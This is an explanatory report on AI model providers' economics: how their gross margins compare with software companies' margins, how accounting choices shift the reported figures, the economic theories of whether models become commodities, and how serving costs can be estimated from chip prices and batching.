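# Gross margins of AI model providers compared with software companies, and whether AI capability becomes a commodity

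## What gross margin measures and why software companies have high ones

Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue that remains after it pays the direct costs of delivering what it sold. Software as a service (SaaS) companies, which run software themselves and rent it to customers over the internet, usually have gross margins of 70 to 80%. Model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Like SaaS companies, they sell over the internet, and many of their customers pay by the month. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered its shares for sale, carries the industry code for prepackaged software. But model providers have different costs, because every answer from a large model requires computing on expensive chips, which the provider must pay for. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla,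 Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts the 2025 gross margins of OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly 30 to 40%.

Investors and AI companies disagree about how long this difference in margins will last and which companies will earn the profit. If rival models become interchangeable, competition could push their prices down to cost, and the profit would go instead to application companies (which build products on the models), cloud companies that rent out computing, or chipmakers. Both debates rely on margin figures, which companies can calculate in several defensible ways.

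### Two income statements

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers over a period. Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering what it sold, such as hosting, customer support and payment fees. It excludes research, marketing and administration. The two margins that matter here are:

Gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

Operating margin = (revenue − all operating costs) ÷ revenue

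"All operating costs" means cost of revenue plus research, marketing and administration. The statements below use invented round numbers and give each company $100 of revenue.

| Illustrative figures, in dollars | SaaS company | Model provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Computing for paying customers | 12 | 40 |
| Computing for free users | 0 | 15 |
| Customer support and payment fees | 13 | 5 |
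| **Cost of revenue** | **25** | **60** |
| **Gross profit** | **75** | **40** |
| Computing for training models | 0 | 90 |
| Other research and development | 20 | 40 |
| Sales and marketing | 40 | 20 |
| Administration | 10 | 10 |
| **Operating profit** | **5** | **−120** |

Out of $100 in revenue, the SaaS company spends $12 on servers and $13 on its support desk and card fees, which leaves a gross margin of 75%. It spends another $70 on engineers, salespeople and managers, so its operating margin is only 5%. The model provider spends $55 on serving costs, meaning the computing that answers users' requests. After support and fees, its gross margin is 40%. Its research costs more than its revenue, and its operating margin is −120%.

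The invented provider's finances are, if anything, better than a real provider's. Where's Your Ed At published figures from OpenAI's audited 2024 accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI had $3.7 billion in revenue and $2.65 billion in cost of revenue. It also spent $7.81 billion on research and development, $1.11 billion on sales and marketing, and $907 million on administration. For every $100 of revenue, it spent about $72 on delivery and $211 on research and development.

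### Why the software margin is high, and why investors care

Writing a payroll program may take hundreds of engineers several years. Once it exists, each additional customer needs only a little server time, some storage and occasional support. Hosting costs little because looking up a record in a database uses very little computing. Gross margin also excludes the expensive part of the business, writing the software, because accountants classify it as research and development.

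*Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide* (Hernandez, 2025) reports a median gross margin of nearly 77% in 2025 for about a hundred listed SaaS companies, up from the low 70s a few years before. In January 2026, the venture investor Tunguz found a median of 76.1% among 69 listed companies that sell software to businesses, with the middle half between 68.7% and 81.2%. So 76 or 77% is a fair benchmark for a typical listed SaaS company. *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), compiled by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran at NYU Stern, lists gross margins of 34.4% for all American companies outside finance, about 26% for grocers and 10% for carmakers.

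Investors care about gross margin because it limits what a company can earn once its growth slows. Suppose the SaaS company in the table triples its revenue to $300. At the same gross margin, its gross profit rises from $75 to $225. If its other costs only double, from $70 to $140, it earns $85, an operating margin of 28%. With the same revenue, a company with a 40% gross margin has only $120 of gross profit, so to earn $85 it could spend only $35 on research, marketing and administration. Sevilla and colleagues call gross margin arguably the better guide to long-run profit because marketing costs typically grow more slowly than revenue. PitchBook (2026), a financial-data firm, says private equity was drawn to software by gross margins of about 70% and the potential for operating margins of 30% at scale.

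Gross margin sets a ceiling on profit, and plenty of software companies stay far below theirs. In Tunguz's group, the median net margin, which is profit after all expenses including interest and tax, was −0.9%. Sales and marketing alone took 40 to 60% of revenue. He found no significant correlation between the companies' net margins and how fast they grew, which weakens the usual defence that they are spending to grow. According to SaaS Capital, a lender to software companies, the median operating margin of listed SaaS companies rose from −21% in mid-2022 to 3% in February 2026. Damodaran's figure for 309 software companies is much higher, at 33%. The likeliest explanation is that his sector figures give most weight to giants such as Microsoft, while a median counts every company equally. If so, the promise of high profit at maturity has come true mainly for the few companies that became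 very large.

### Tokens, training and prices

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The model processes the customer's text (the input tokens), then produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another round of calculation, so longer answers cost more to produce. Many current models also write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses computing even when the customer never sees it.

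To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. The cost of training is the same however many people later use the model. Serving, or inference, means running the trained model to answer requests, and its cost rises with every request. The balance between the two varies a good deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving. Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese provider, spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025 and $9 million on serving.

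Model providers charge in three main ways. Software developers usually pay per token, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. At an illustrative $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.007. Individuals and office workers mostly pay a flat monthly subscription, so the margin depends on how much each person uses the product. A $20 plan is very profitable if a subscriber's requests cost $4 to serve but loses money if they cost $50. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also resell models to their own business customers through the regular cloud bill, keeping part of the money and passing on the rest.

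Ordinary software companies that charge by use also seem to have lower gross margins. Aleph's *What's a good SaaS gross margin?* (2026), a survey of 342 SaaS and AI companies, reports a median gross margin of 76% across all revenue, but 62% for companies that price purely by usage. Aleph sells finance software to companies like those it surveyed, but the result is plausible because companies tend to charge by use for things that are expensive to provide.

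### Accounting choices that move the margin

The same business can report very different gross margins. The next table takes the illustrative model provider from above and changes one thing at a time.

| Treatment | Gross margin |
| --- | --- |
| As in the statement above | 40% |
| Free users' computing under marketing | 55% |
| Training computing in cost of revenue | −50% |
| A fifth of revenue shared with a cloud partner, in cost of revenue | 20% |
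| All sales through a reseller that keeps a fifth, net recording | 25% |

Free users matter most at OpenAI, because the great majority of people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Their computing can be counted as a cost of running the service, or as marketing, since the free version advertises the paid one. Sevilla and colleagues, working from press reports, estimate that free users took 40 to 50% of OpenAI's serving cost in 2025, or around $4 billion. PitchBook (2026) estimates about $2.9 billion. On Sevilla and colleagues' figures, OpenAI kept 33% of its 2025 revenue if free users' computing is counted as a cost of running the service, and about 66% if it is not. OpenAI's internal measure, the compute margin, counts only the computing for paying users.

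How OpenAI books this cost in its formal accounts is less clear. TechSpot gives its audited cost of revenue for 2025 as $7.5 billion, which is less than the $8.8 billion that Sevilla and colleagues infer for serving alone. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, included $6.05 billion in cost of revenue, $10.59 billion in research and $527 million in sales and marketing. Both the low cost of revenue and the marketing payments would make sense if OpenAI books part of the free users' computing as marketing, but neither proves that it does.

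AI providers normally count the cost of training a model as research, as software companies do with the cost of writing software, so it doesn't reduce gross margin. But a payroll program can earn money for a decade with modest upkeep, whereas GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the second half of 2025, was replaced after four months. If a provider must keep training new models just to keep its customers, training looks more like a running cost. By Epoch AI's figures, including it would have lowered Anthropic's reported 2025 gross margin from 40% to about −51%. Anthropic's prospectus can also be used to calculate revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure, a broader ratio that includes training but isn't a gross margin. This was $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), and $1.72 in the third, according to Sacra.

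Revenue sharing is a narrower problem that again mostly affects OpenAI. Under a deal dating from 2019, OpenAI gives Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports put at about 20%. Sevilla and colleagues note that standard accounting would include this payment in cost of revenue, but they leave it out of their estimate because they see it as a division of profit between partners rather than a cost of running models. That is reasonable for judging whether models in general are profitable, but not for valuing OpenAI's shares. Including the payment would lower their estimate by about twenty percentage points.

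The revenue a model provider records from sales through cloud resellers depends on its role in the sale. Say a customer pays Amazon $100 to use a model, and Amazon keeps $20. If the provider is the "principal", meaning roughly that it controls the service until the customer receives it, it records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. If it is Amazon's supplier, it records $80 of revenue. Accountants call these gross and net recording. Under gross recording, if the provider's other costs of revenue are $60, its gross margin is 20% when it counts Amazon's $20 as a cost of revenue and 40% when it counts the $20 as marketing. The provider ends up with the same amount of money in every case. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would scrutinize this classification, and Cape Fear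 Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, named it as the choice that would shape the company's revenue figure. Comparisons of two providers' revenues or margins can therefore mislead if the providers classify these sales differently.

### The 2020 essay

The comparison between AI and SaaS margins predates ChatGPT and goes back to an essay by Casado and Bornstein (2020), two partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)*, they wrote that the AI companies they dealt with often had gross margins of 50 to 60%, compared with 60 to 80% or more for SaaS and 30 to 50% for service businesses such as consultancies. Their SaaS range came from listed companies and their services range from annual reports. The AI range came from several interviews with founders, and they called the pattern anecdotal.

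Casado and Bornstein attributed the lower margins to computing and labour costs. AI companies often spent 25% of revenue or more on cloud services, because running a model takes more arithmetic than reading from a database, images and video take a lot of storage and processing, and changing data forced companies to keep retraining their models. Many also spent up to 10 or 15% of revenue on cleaning and labelling data by hand, and some kept staff on duty to take over cases the model couldn't handle. Casado and Bornstein saw the two costs as linked, since every input has to go to either a machine or a person, so cutting one cost tends to raise the other. They expected both to shrink, but never to the near-zero level of SaaS. They also advised founders not to let variable costs "hide in R&D", an early form of the argument about training.

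Determined AI's *What Andreessen Horowitz Got Wrong About AI* followed about a month later. It accepted the description of AI companies in 2020 but disputed the forecast. It argued that margins were low because the industry was young and lacked proper tools, and that better tools would raise them. Determined AI sold such tools, so it had a commercial interest in this argument.

Later evidence is inconclusive. Upstarts Media's *Startups Are Learning What AI Profits Look Like* (2026) reports a survey of about 300 executives by the investment firm ICONIQ, in which gross margins on AI products averaged 41% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, with 52% projected for 2026. Margins were rising, as Determined AI had said they would, but in 2025 they were still below the range that Casado and Bornstein had thought disappointing. However, today's AI companies are not really comparable with those of 2020. A typical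 AI start-up in 2020 trained its own fairly small model, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to the essay. Many application companies today buy access to a model that cost far more to develop, and the price they pay includes whatever margin the model provider earns.

### Commodities

Casado and Bornstein also argued that a technical lead was hard to keep, because researchers published new model designs openly, anyone could download trained models from open-source libraries, and data gave less protection from competitors than founders hoped. They listed the "commoditization of AI models" among the weaknesses of AI businesses.

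A commodity is a good whose buyers treat the sellers as interchangeable. A miller who wants wheat of a given grade doesn't care which farm grew it, so no farmer can charge more than the others. Competition then drives the price towards marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. For a model provider, the unit is usually a million tokens. Marginal cost is narrower than cost of revenue, which may also include support staff and chips that the company has rented but isn't using.

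Two questions remain. The first is how far model providers' gross margins fall below the SaaS benchmark of about 76%, on comparable accounting, and whether the gap is closing. The second is whether buyers treat models as interchangeable enough to force prices down to marginal cost, and which companies keep the profit if they do. These questions need separate answers. A provider with no serious rival could still have a low gross margin if its model were expensive to run or most of its users paid nothing. Margins can also rise while prices fall: if the price of a million tokens drops from $10 to $2 and the cost of serving them drops from $6 to $1, the gross margin rises from 40% to 50%.

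## What economic theory predicts about prices and profits

The claim that AI models will become commodities applies one of the simplest theories of competition in economics. It runs in five steps:

1. Several providers sell models that do the same work about equally well.
2. Customers can move from one provider to another at little cost.
3. Customers therefore buy from whoever is cheapest, and each provider gains by undercutting the others.
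4. The undercutting stops only at marginal cost, because below that every extra sale loses money.
5. At that price, revenue pays for serving and nothing else, so no provider recovers what it spent on training.

Steps 3 and 4 come from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published the idea in 1883, and economists call the process Bertrand competition. Two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost, so adding more does not lower it further.

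### Two providers with the same model

Suppose two providers have each spent $1 billion training models that customers consider identical. Each provider spends $2 to serve a million tokens, and customers use a total of 500 trillion tokens a year. If both charge $10 per million tokens, each sells 250 trillion tokens and keeps $2 billion a year after serving costs, enough to recover its training costs in six months. But if one provider cuts its price to $9.90, it takes the whole market and keeps $3.95 billion a year. Its rival then cuts its price to $9.80. The cuts end at $2, where revenue only covers serving costs, so each provider has a gross margin of zero and recovers none of the $1 billion it spent on training.

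Neither provider can add a little to the price to recover its training cost, since its customers would leave. The $1 billion is gone whatever price it sets. The training cost does matter earlier, when a company decides whether to train a model at all. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, state the condition under which training pays:

(price − serving cost) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost

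Usage in later years counts for less here because money earned later is worth less. When price equals serving cost, the left side is zero, so neither provider would have spent the $1 billion if it had foreseen the price war. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) also separates the pricing decision from the development decision. It first analyzes pricing among providers with identical technology and sunk development costs, and then examines whether they would have developed that technology.

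The argument implies that a market with many sellers charging cost is unstable. Either someone keeps funding the losses, or providers drop out until one is left, and that one can raise its price.

Step 4 also assumes that providers have the same costs. If one provider could serve the same model for $1, it would charge just under $2, keep every customer and have a gross margin of nearly 50%. Competition pushes the price down to the second-lowest cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) designs a platform where providers bid for users' tasks in an auction and the runner-up's bid sets the price. Users may pay less than today's fixed prices when the providers' costs are close, and more when one provider's costs are much lower than the next provider's.

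### What a better model is worth

Suppose one of the two providers now has a better model, and buyers value the improvement at $3 per million tokens, perhaps because it saves that much in staff time spent correcting mistakes. The weaker provider can't charge less than $2, so buyers will pay the leader up to $5. The leader can win the whole market at $5, with a gross margin of 60%, so it has no reason to charge less. Economists call this limit pricing. Banerjee and Wang prove the rule for service firms, such as law practices, that compete with a generic AI service, and the same reasoning applies to competing models.

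The leader now earns $3 per million tokens towards the $1 billion cost of training its model. To break even, it must sell about 333 trillion tokens before the rival catches up. After that, the price falls to $2, which leaves nothing to put towards training.

| Length of the lead | Sales needed per month to repay training | Result if the leader sells 30 trillion tokens a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
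| 3 months | 111 trillion tokens | −$730 million |
| 6 months | 56 trillion tokens | −$460 million |
| 12 months | 28 trillion tokens | +$80 million |
| 24 months | 14 trillion tokens | +$1.16 billion |

At 30 trillion tokens a month, the leader breaks even after about eleven months. If buyers valued the improvement at only $1.50, the leader would have to sell 667 trillion tokens, which would take about 22 months. A provider that has lost its lead has to train a new model to earn anything above cost, so providers have a new training cost to recover with each generation of models.

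Real buyers value quality differently. A bank checking contracts might pay $20 more per million tokens for the better model, while a shop sorting customer emails might see no difference. The leader may then earn the most by charging the bank a high price and leaving the shop to its rival. If the rival has no other competitors, it can also charge more than $2. But when five companies offer the weaker model, competition for the shop's business lowers that model's price to $2, while the bank keeps paying for the better one.

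### Why there may be few providers

Because the cost of training doesn't grow with use, the average cost of a token falls as sales rise. In the example, a provider that sells 100 trillion tokens over a model's life must cover $10 of training and $2 of serving per million tokens. At 1,000 trillion tokens, the training cost falls to $1 per million and the serving cost stays at $2. If two providers split those 1,000 trillion tokens equally, each has costs of $4 per million, compared with $3 for a single provider. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one seller can supply all of it more cheaply than two.

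Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, list the fixed costs of a leading AI model as computing, data and skilled staff, and describe the cost of running it as low by comparison. A provider can also adapt one model to many industries with small changes, which spreads the fixed costs further. Companies that start early secure the scarce chips and researchers, and they have become more secretive about their methods. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few companies to set the price of the most capable models. They expected intense competition among less capable models, for which chips and engineers are easier to find. They also noted that several companies were giving chatbots away in 2023, apparently to win market share, and that businesses built on one provider's model might struggle to leave if its prices rose later.

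Fourteen months later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a more competitive market. They counted 16 developers whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. The top-ranked model's expected win rate against the fourth-ranked one was only about 58%. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered variable costs, and Korinek and Vipra judged the market to be close to Bertrand competition. They still thought that economies of scale might concentrate it in the future.

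This change of view within 14 months is a good reason not to rely on fixed costs alone. High training costs didn't keep rivals out while investors were willing to fund many separate attempts at a future prize. The theory predicts where a market settles once companies must cover their costs from revenue, but not how long that takes, so a few years of crowded competition can't refute it. The leaderboard is also limited evidence, because two models that please users equally often on everyday questions may differ a great deal on the hard tasks for which companies pay most.

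The tendency toward natural monopoly is also weaker in AI than in ordinary software, because serving is expensive. If a provider doubles its sales from 1,000 to 2,000 trillion tokens, its average cost falls only from $3 to $2.50. For a software company whose extra customers cost almost nothing, doubling sales would cut average cost by nearly half. So high serving costs, which lower a provider's gross margin, also make it easier for smaller rivals to survive.

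### Scarce chips

Bertrand's theory assumes that a provider that cuts its price can serve every customer who wants to buy. A provider with only enough chips for half the market can't do that, and if its chips are already fully used, it gains nothing from cutting its price.

Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, analysed sellers that first decide how much to produce and then compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the outcome is the same as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, where companies choose quantities instead of prices. The sellers produce less than Bertrand's would, and the price stays above cost.

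To see how much this could matter, suppose that customers would buy 400 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, and another 100 trillion for every dollar that the price falls. Capacity and serving together cost $2 per million tokens, and each provider spends $1 billion a year on training. All the models are identical. Cournot's formula then gives these results:

| Number of providers | Price per million tokens | Gross margin | Gross profit of each | After training |
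| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $8.00 | 75% | $3.6 billion | +$2.6 billion |
| 2 | $6.00 | 67% | $1.6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| 3 | $5.00 | 60% | $0.9 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 4 | $4.40 | 55% | $0.58 billion | −$0.42 billion |

This market can support two providers, but a third would fall slightly short of recovering its training cost. With two, the gross margin is 67%, not far below that of a typical SaaS company, even though customers see no difference between the models. Interchangeable products therefore lead to thin margins only if at least one provider also has spare capacity.

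The theory fits AI fairly well over short periods. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) describes the capacity to serve models as scarce, costly and perishable, since providers can't save unused chip time to sell later. A new model can raise demand within hours, but moving chips from one model to another is slow and costly. The theory fits less well over several years, because providers can order more chips.

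A glut has the opposite effect. Suppose $1.50 of the $2 serving cost is rent under a take-or-pay contract, which obliges the provider to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. When chips stand idle, serving another million tokens costs the provider only $0.50, and a price war could push the price most of the way down to that level. At a price of $1, the provider would report a gross margin of −100% or worse but still be better off than if it had sold nothing.

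### The cost of leaving

Switching costs protect a provider even when a rival has an equally good model and plenty of chips. Suppose a customer buys 1 trillion tokens a year and would have to spend $500,000 rewriting and retesting its software to change models. If the rival charges $2 per million tokens, the current provider can charge about $2.50, because the customer would need a full year of savings to recover the cost of switching. For a customer with ten times the usage and the same switching cost, the premium shrinks to about 5 cents. Switching costs therefore protect a provider most when its customers are small, and over short periods.

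*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces these costs to experience. As an application company works with one provider's model, it learns the model's strengths and failures, which makes further work with that model cheaper. The paper's theory covers two periods. An established provider sets its fee and decides how much technical information to publish, knowing that a rival will arrive in the second period. Publishing more makes the provider's model easier to use, but some of the information also helps the application company adopt the rival's model.

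The provider's best strategy depends on how much the customer's experience is worth. If it is worth little, the provider charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that the customer will leave, which Xu and colleagues call "Harvest". If it is worth more, the provider keeps the fee high but withholds information to make leaving harder ("Defend"). If it is worth a great deal, the provider charges a low fee at first, so that the customer uses the model heavily and then has good reason to stay ("Dominate"). Customers are harder to keep when they can carry their experience over to another model.

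These results make it hard to infer pricing power from list prices, since a low price may come from a provider with no pricing power or from one that is building it. Customer loyalty is also an ambiguous sign of pricing power. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that cheap releases limit what providers of closed models can charge for a given quality even if no user switches. It also describes how MCP, a shared standard for connecting models to other software, has made switching easier, although each provider's own format for such connections still takes some work to replace.

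### Selling to companies that compete with each other

Many of a model provider's customers are application companies that compete for the same users. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) presents a mathematical model of one provider and two such companies. Its running example is legal assistants that competing companies build on OpenAI's models.

The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning (further training of the model on a customer's own data) and another for answering requests. Each of the two application companies then decides how much data to use. More data makes its product better, but the company's cost of cleaning the data and the provider's cost of training both rise with the square of the amount. Finally, the application companies set their own prices. Each one's sales depend on its price and quality and on how these compare with its rival's.

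The results depend on what the application companies compete over:

- When they compete harder on quality, they buy more fine-tuning. The provider's profit always rises and theirs always falls.
- When they compete harder on price, more people use their products, but the companies invest less in fine-tuning. The provider gains unless competition on quality is also strong. The application companies can gain too, if the provider lowers its own prices enough to make up for their lower ones.
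- When the computing for fine-tuning gets cheaper, the provider always gains. The application companies lose if that cost is still high, and gain once it is low enough.

A provider in this position profits from its customers' rivalry. But Qian and colleagues assume that position, since their application companies cannot buy from anyone else. They also assume that answering requests costs the provider nothing, which removes the cost that separates model providers from SaaS companies. Their results describe who gains if models do not become a commodity. If a second provider offered an identical model, Bertrand's argument implies that competition would push the price of answering requests down to the assumed cost of zero.

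In Banerjee and Wang's theory, a firm selling a better service competes with cheaper, generic providers that buy from the same model supplier. If the supplier raises its price, the generic providers have to charge more, and the better firm can raise its own price in proportion. The share of its revenue spent on the model doesn't change. Higher model prices therefore needn't reduce application companies' margins, as long as all the competitors buy from the same supplier. That condition would fail if a competitor ran a cheap open-weight model, which any company with suitable hardware can download and use.

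Some providers also sell applications. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) studies a provider that could give rival applications worse service, such as slower responses. The provider would win some of their users but lose the fees those rivals pay. It has more reason to do this when its own application has a high profit margin, and less when the fees are high or rivals leave readily, including by moving to another provider. So if competition between providers makes moving easier, it also gives application companies some protection against worse service.

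### Why a company might give a model away

Application companies, cloud companies and chipmakers all gain when models are cheap. Suppose an application company sells a service for $100, pays $40 to a model provider and has $20 of other costs, which leaves it $40. If the model's price falls to $10, the company keeps $70, or it can cut its own price and win more customers. Cloud companies gain because people use cheap models more, and that use runs on rented computers. Economists call such products complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Every company in the chain would like the sellers of its complements to compete fiercely while it faces no competition itself.

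This gives some companies a reason to release models for free. Korinek and Vipra observe that Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models didn't undercut its main source of revenue and may have helped people who make content for its platforms. Another explanation they give is that Meta started late and the first Llama was clearly worse than the best models of early 2023, so a free release was the only way to matter in the market. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud service.

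Free models cast doubt on the weakest part of the theory of price competition, the prediction that loss-making providers will eventually leave. A company that earns its return through advertising or cloud rental doesn't have to recover its training costs from token sales, so it can hold prices down for as long as its main business benefits. That benefit may not last. According to Xu and colleagues, Meta made Llama widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it released a new model, Muse Spark, only through its own applications and a paid-access interface, with no version to download. The change fits the explanation that Meta gave models away because they weren't good enough to sell.

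### From "We Have No Moat" to "The End of the Foundation Model Era"

Investors use the word "moat" for anything that protects a company's profits from competitors. In May 2023, a memo by a senior Google engineer leaked under the title "We Have No Moat". The engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, that volunteers working on open models could add features the companies' own teams could not, and that small models could approach the abilities of large ones by training on the large models' answers. Vipra and Korinek replied that models trained this way sounded like the originals on general questions but lacked their range. They agreed with the engineer that a company might dominate by controlling the tools and products around a model.

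Since then, the debate has shifted from whether competition would come to how it affects profits. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), competition became a bigger cause of falling prices than technology in May 2024. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* takes a middle position: efficient newcomers hold prices down, but some providers still earn more than their costs because they invested heavily in the past.

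Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, makes the most sweeping case for commoditisation. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, with a reported training cost of under $6 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected in 2024 that training a leading model would cost $5 to 10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan concludes that expensive training was never necessary and so never protected providers from competition. He argues that models are interchangeable and that open competition drives their prices towards marginal cost while providers' fixed costs stay enormous. He expects the profit to go to companies with private data, security clearances, systems already embedded in customers' work and a record of reliability.

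Grogan's comparison of training costs is lopsided because it sets DeepSeek's reported cost against a forecast instead of what OpenAI spent on o1. Korinek and Vipra also warn that estimates of training cost usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Grogan himself puts GPT-4's training cost at $60 million to $100 million, which would make DeepSeek's run 10 to 17 times cheaper, a big saving but far smaller than the thousandfold gap in his argument.

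If $6 million does buy a leading model, the market with scarce chips described above has room for 47 profitable providers, compared with two when training costs $1 billion. With 47 providers, the price falls to $2.25 and the gross margin to 11%, which is very close to Grogan's conclusion.

Cheap training takes away the leader's pricing power only if it lets rivals catch up sooner. Grogan is right if $6 million can train a model that matches the best one on sale today. If it can only match last year's best, the leader still has something better to sell, and cheap training helps the leader as well. With a lead worth $3 per million tokens, the leader would recover a $6 million training cost after selling 2 trillion tokens, instead of the 333 trillion needed to recover about $1 billion. Grogan says that open models had already drawn level "for most tasks", but a better model may command the highest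 price on the remaining tasks.

He also treats the losses of OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign of the commodity trap, but heavy spending on research also causes losses. If prices had fallen to marginal cost, the two companies' 2025 gross margins would have been near or below zero, instead of roughly 30 to 40%.

*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) agrees that "the model is becoming the commodity" but argues that the market still lacks a trusted institution to certify the quality of AI answers, the way wheat is graded. Buyers can count tokens, but companies that can't judge quality send even trivial work to the most expensive model. If this is right, well-known providers can charge extra for work that a cheaper model would do just as well, and they would lose that income if testing improved.

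### What evidence could contradict each theory

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price competition between identical models | Soon after rivals match a model, its price falls to the second-lowest serving cost | Several sellers of equally good models, with chips to spare, keep prices well above cost for a year or more |
| Quality lead | The extra price lasts as long as the lead | Buyers go on paying extra after rivals do equally well on their own tasks, or never pay extra for a clearly better model |
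| Switching costs | Customers stay with a dearer model of equal quality, small customers most of all | Much of the spending moves within weeks of a better or cheaper release |
| Scarce capacity | Margins rise in a shortage of chips and fall in a glut | Margins stay high while chips stand idle |
| Natural monopoly | As training gets dearer and outside funding dries up, fewer companies make leading models and their margins rise | The number of such companies holds steady although all of them must live on their own revenue |
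| One provider selling to competing application companies | The provider's profit rises as its customers compete harder on quality, and theirs falls | Application companies' profits rise while providers' profits fall |
| Cheap complements | Companies that earn their money elsewhere keep releasing good models free | They stop, although their main business would still benefit |

The table omits falling token prices because all of these theories are consistent with them. Even a monopolist will usually cut its price if serving gets cheaper. The theories differ in what they predict about the gap between price and serving cost, and how it changes when a rival catches up or chips run short. Providers publish their prices but seldom their serving costs, so outsiders have to estimate the costs from the hardware.

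## What it costs to serve a model, calculated from the hardware

An outsider can estimate the cost of serving a model from the hourly cost of the chips, the number of tokens they can produce in an hour, and the share of that capacity customers use.

Serving cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens per hour at full capacity ÷ share of capacity in use

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and can produce 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour. At full use, a million tokens cost $0.42. If customers use only 40% of the capacity, the provider still pays $3 an hour, and the cost per million tokens rises to $1.04. The table gives the gross margin if computing is the only cost of revenue.

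| Share of capacity in use | Serving cost per million tokens | Gross margin at a price of $5 | Gross margin at a price of $1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $0.42 | 92% | 67% |
| 40% | $1.04 | 79% | 17% |
| 20% | $2.08 | 58% | −67% |

When the price falls from $5 to $1.25, a provider using its chips at full capacity loses 25 percentage points of margin, while one using them at 40% of capacity loses more than 60. A price war therefore does the most damage to the provider that uses the smallest share of its chip capacity, even if all its rivals run the same model on the same hardware.

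### The price of an hour

The $3 is realistic for an H100, the Nvidia chip that many of these calculations use. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, charged $2.98 an hour for one in November 2026 and said CoreWeave, a larger competitor, charged about $6.16. Owning the chips costs less for companies that buy in bulk. *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates $1.17 an hour for the largest cloud companies. At 2,000 tokens a second and full use, those three hourly figures give serving costs of $0.41, $0.86 and $0.16 per million tokens.

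Most of the hourly cost is the chip. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, spread the $350,000 price of a server with eight H100s over two years and get $20 an hour. Electricity adds $1. So a company that owns idle chips can produce extra tokens for about a twentieth of their full cost. In the example above, that is 2 cents per million tokens instead of 42, and prices could fall to 2 cents in a glut.

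### Reading, generating and batching

A model processes the whole prompt at once, at a speed limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. To generate the answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token. Fetching them takes much longer than the arithmetic, so generation speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor.

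*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how fast a small model of 4 billion parameters runs on an H200, a chip with more memory than the H100. The model read about 66,200 tokens a second and generated about 5,170. At the paper's rental price of $3.49 an hour, a million tokens cost 1.5 cents to read and 19 cents to generate.

Generation gets cheaper when many users share each fetch, which engineers call batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the calculation, for one chip and short prompts:

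Time per token for each user = the longer of (a) size of the parameters in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth, and (b) 2 × number of parameters × number of users ÷ arithmetic speed

Chip time per token = time per token for each user ÷ number of users

A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each might run on a chip that can fetch 3.5 trillion bytes and perform 2,000 trillion operations a second. The chip must fetch all the parameters to generate each user's next token, which takes 20 milliseconds, so each user gets 50 tokens a second.

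| Users at once | Tokens per second from the chip | Cost per million tokens at $3 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | $16.67 |
| 40 | 2,000 | $0.42 |
| 286 | 14,300 | $0.06 |

Beyond 286 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so adding users slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper. Real systems usually stay well below that number because they also need memory for each user's conversation.

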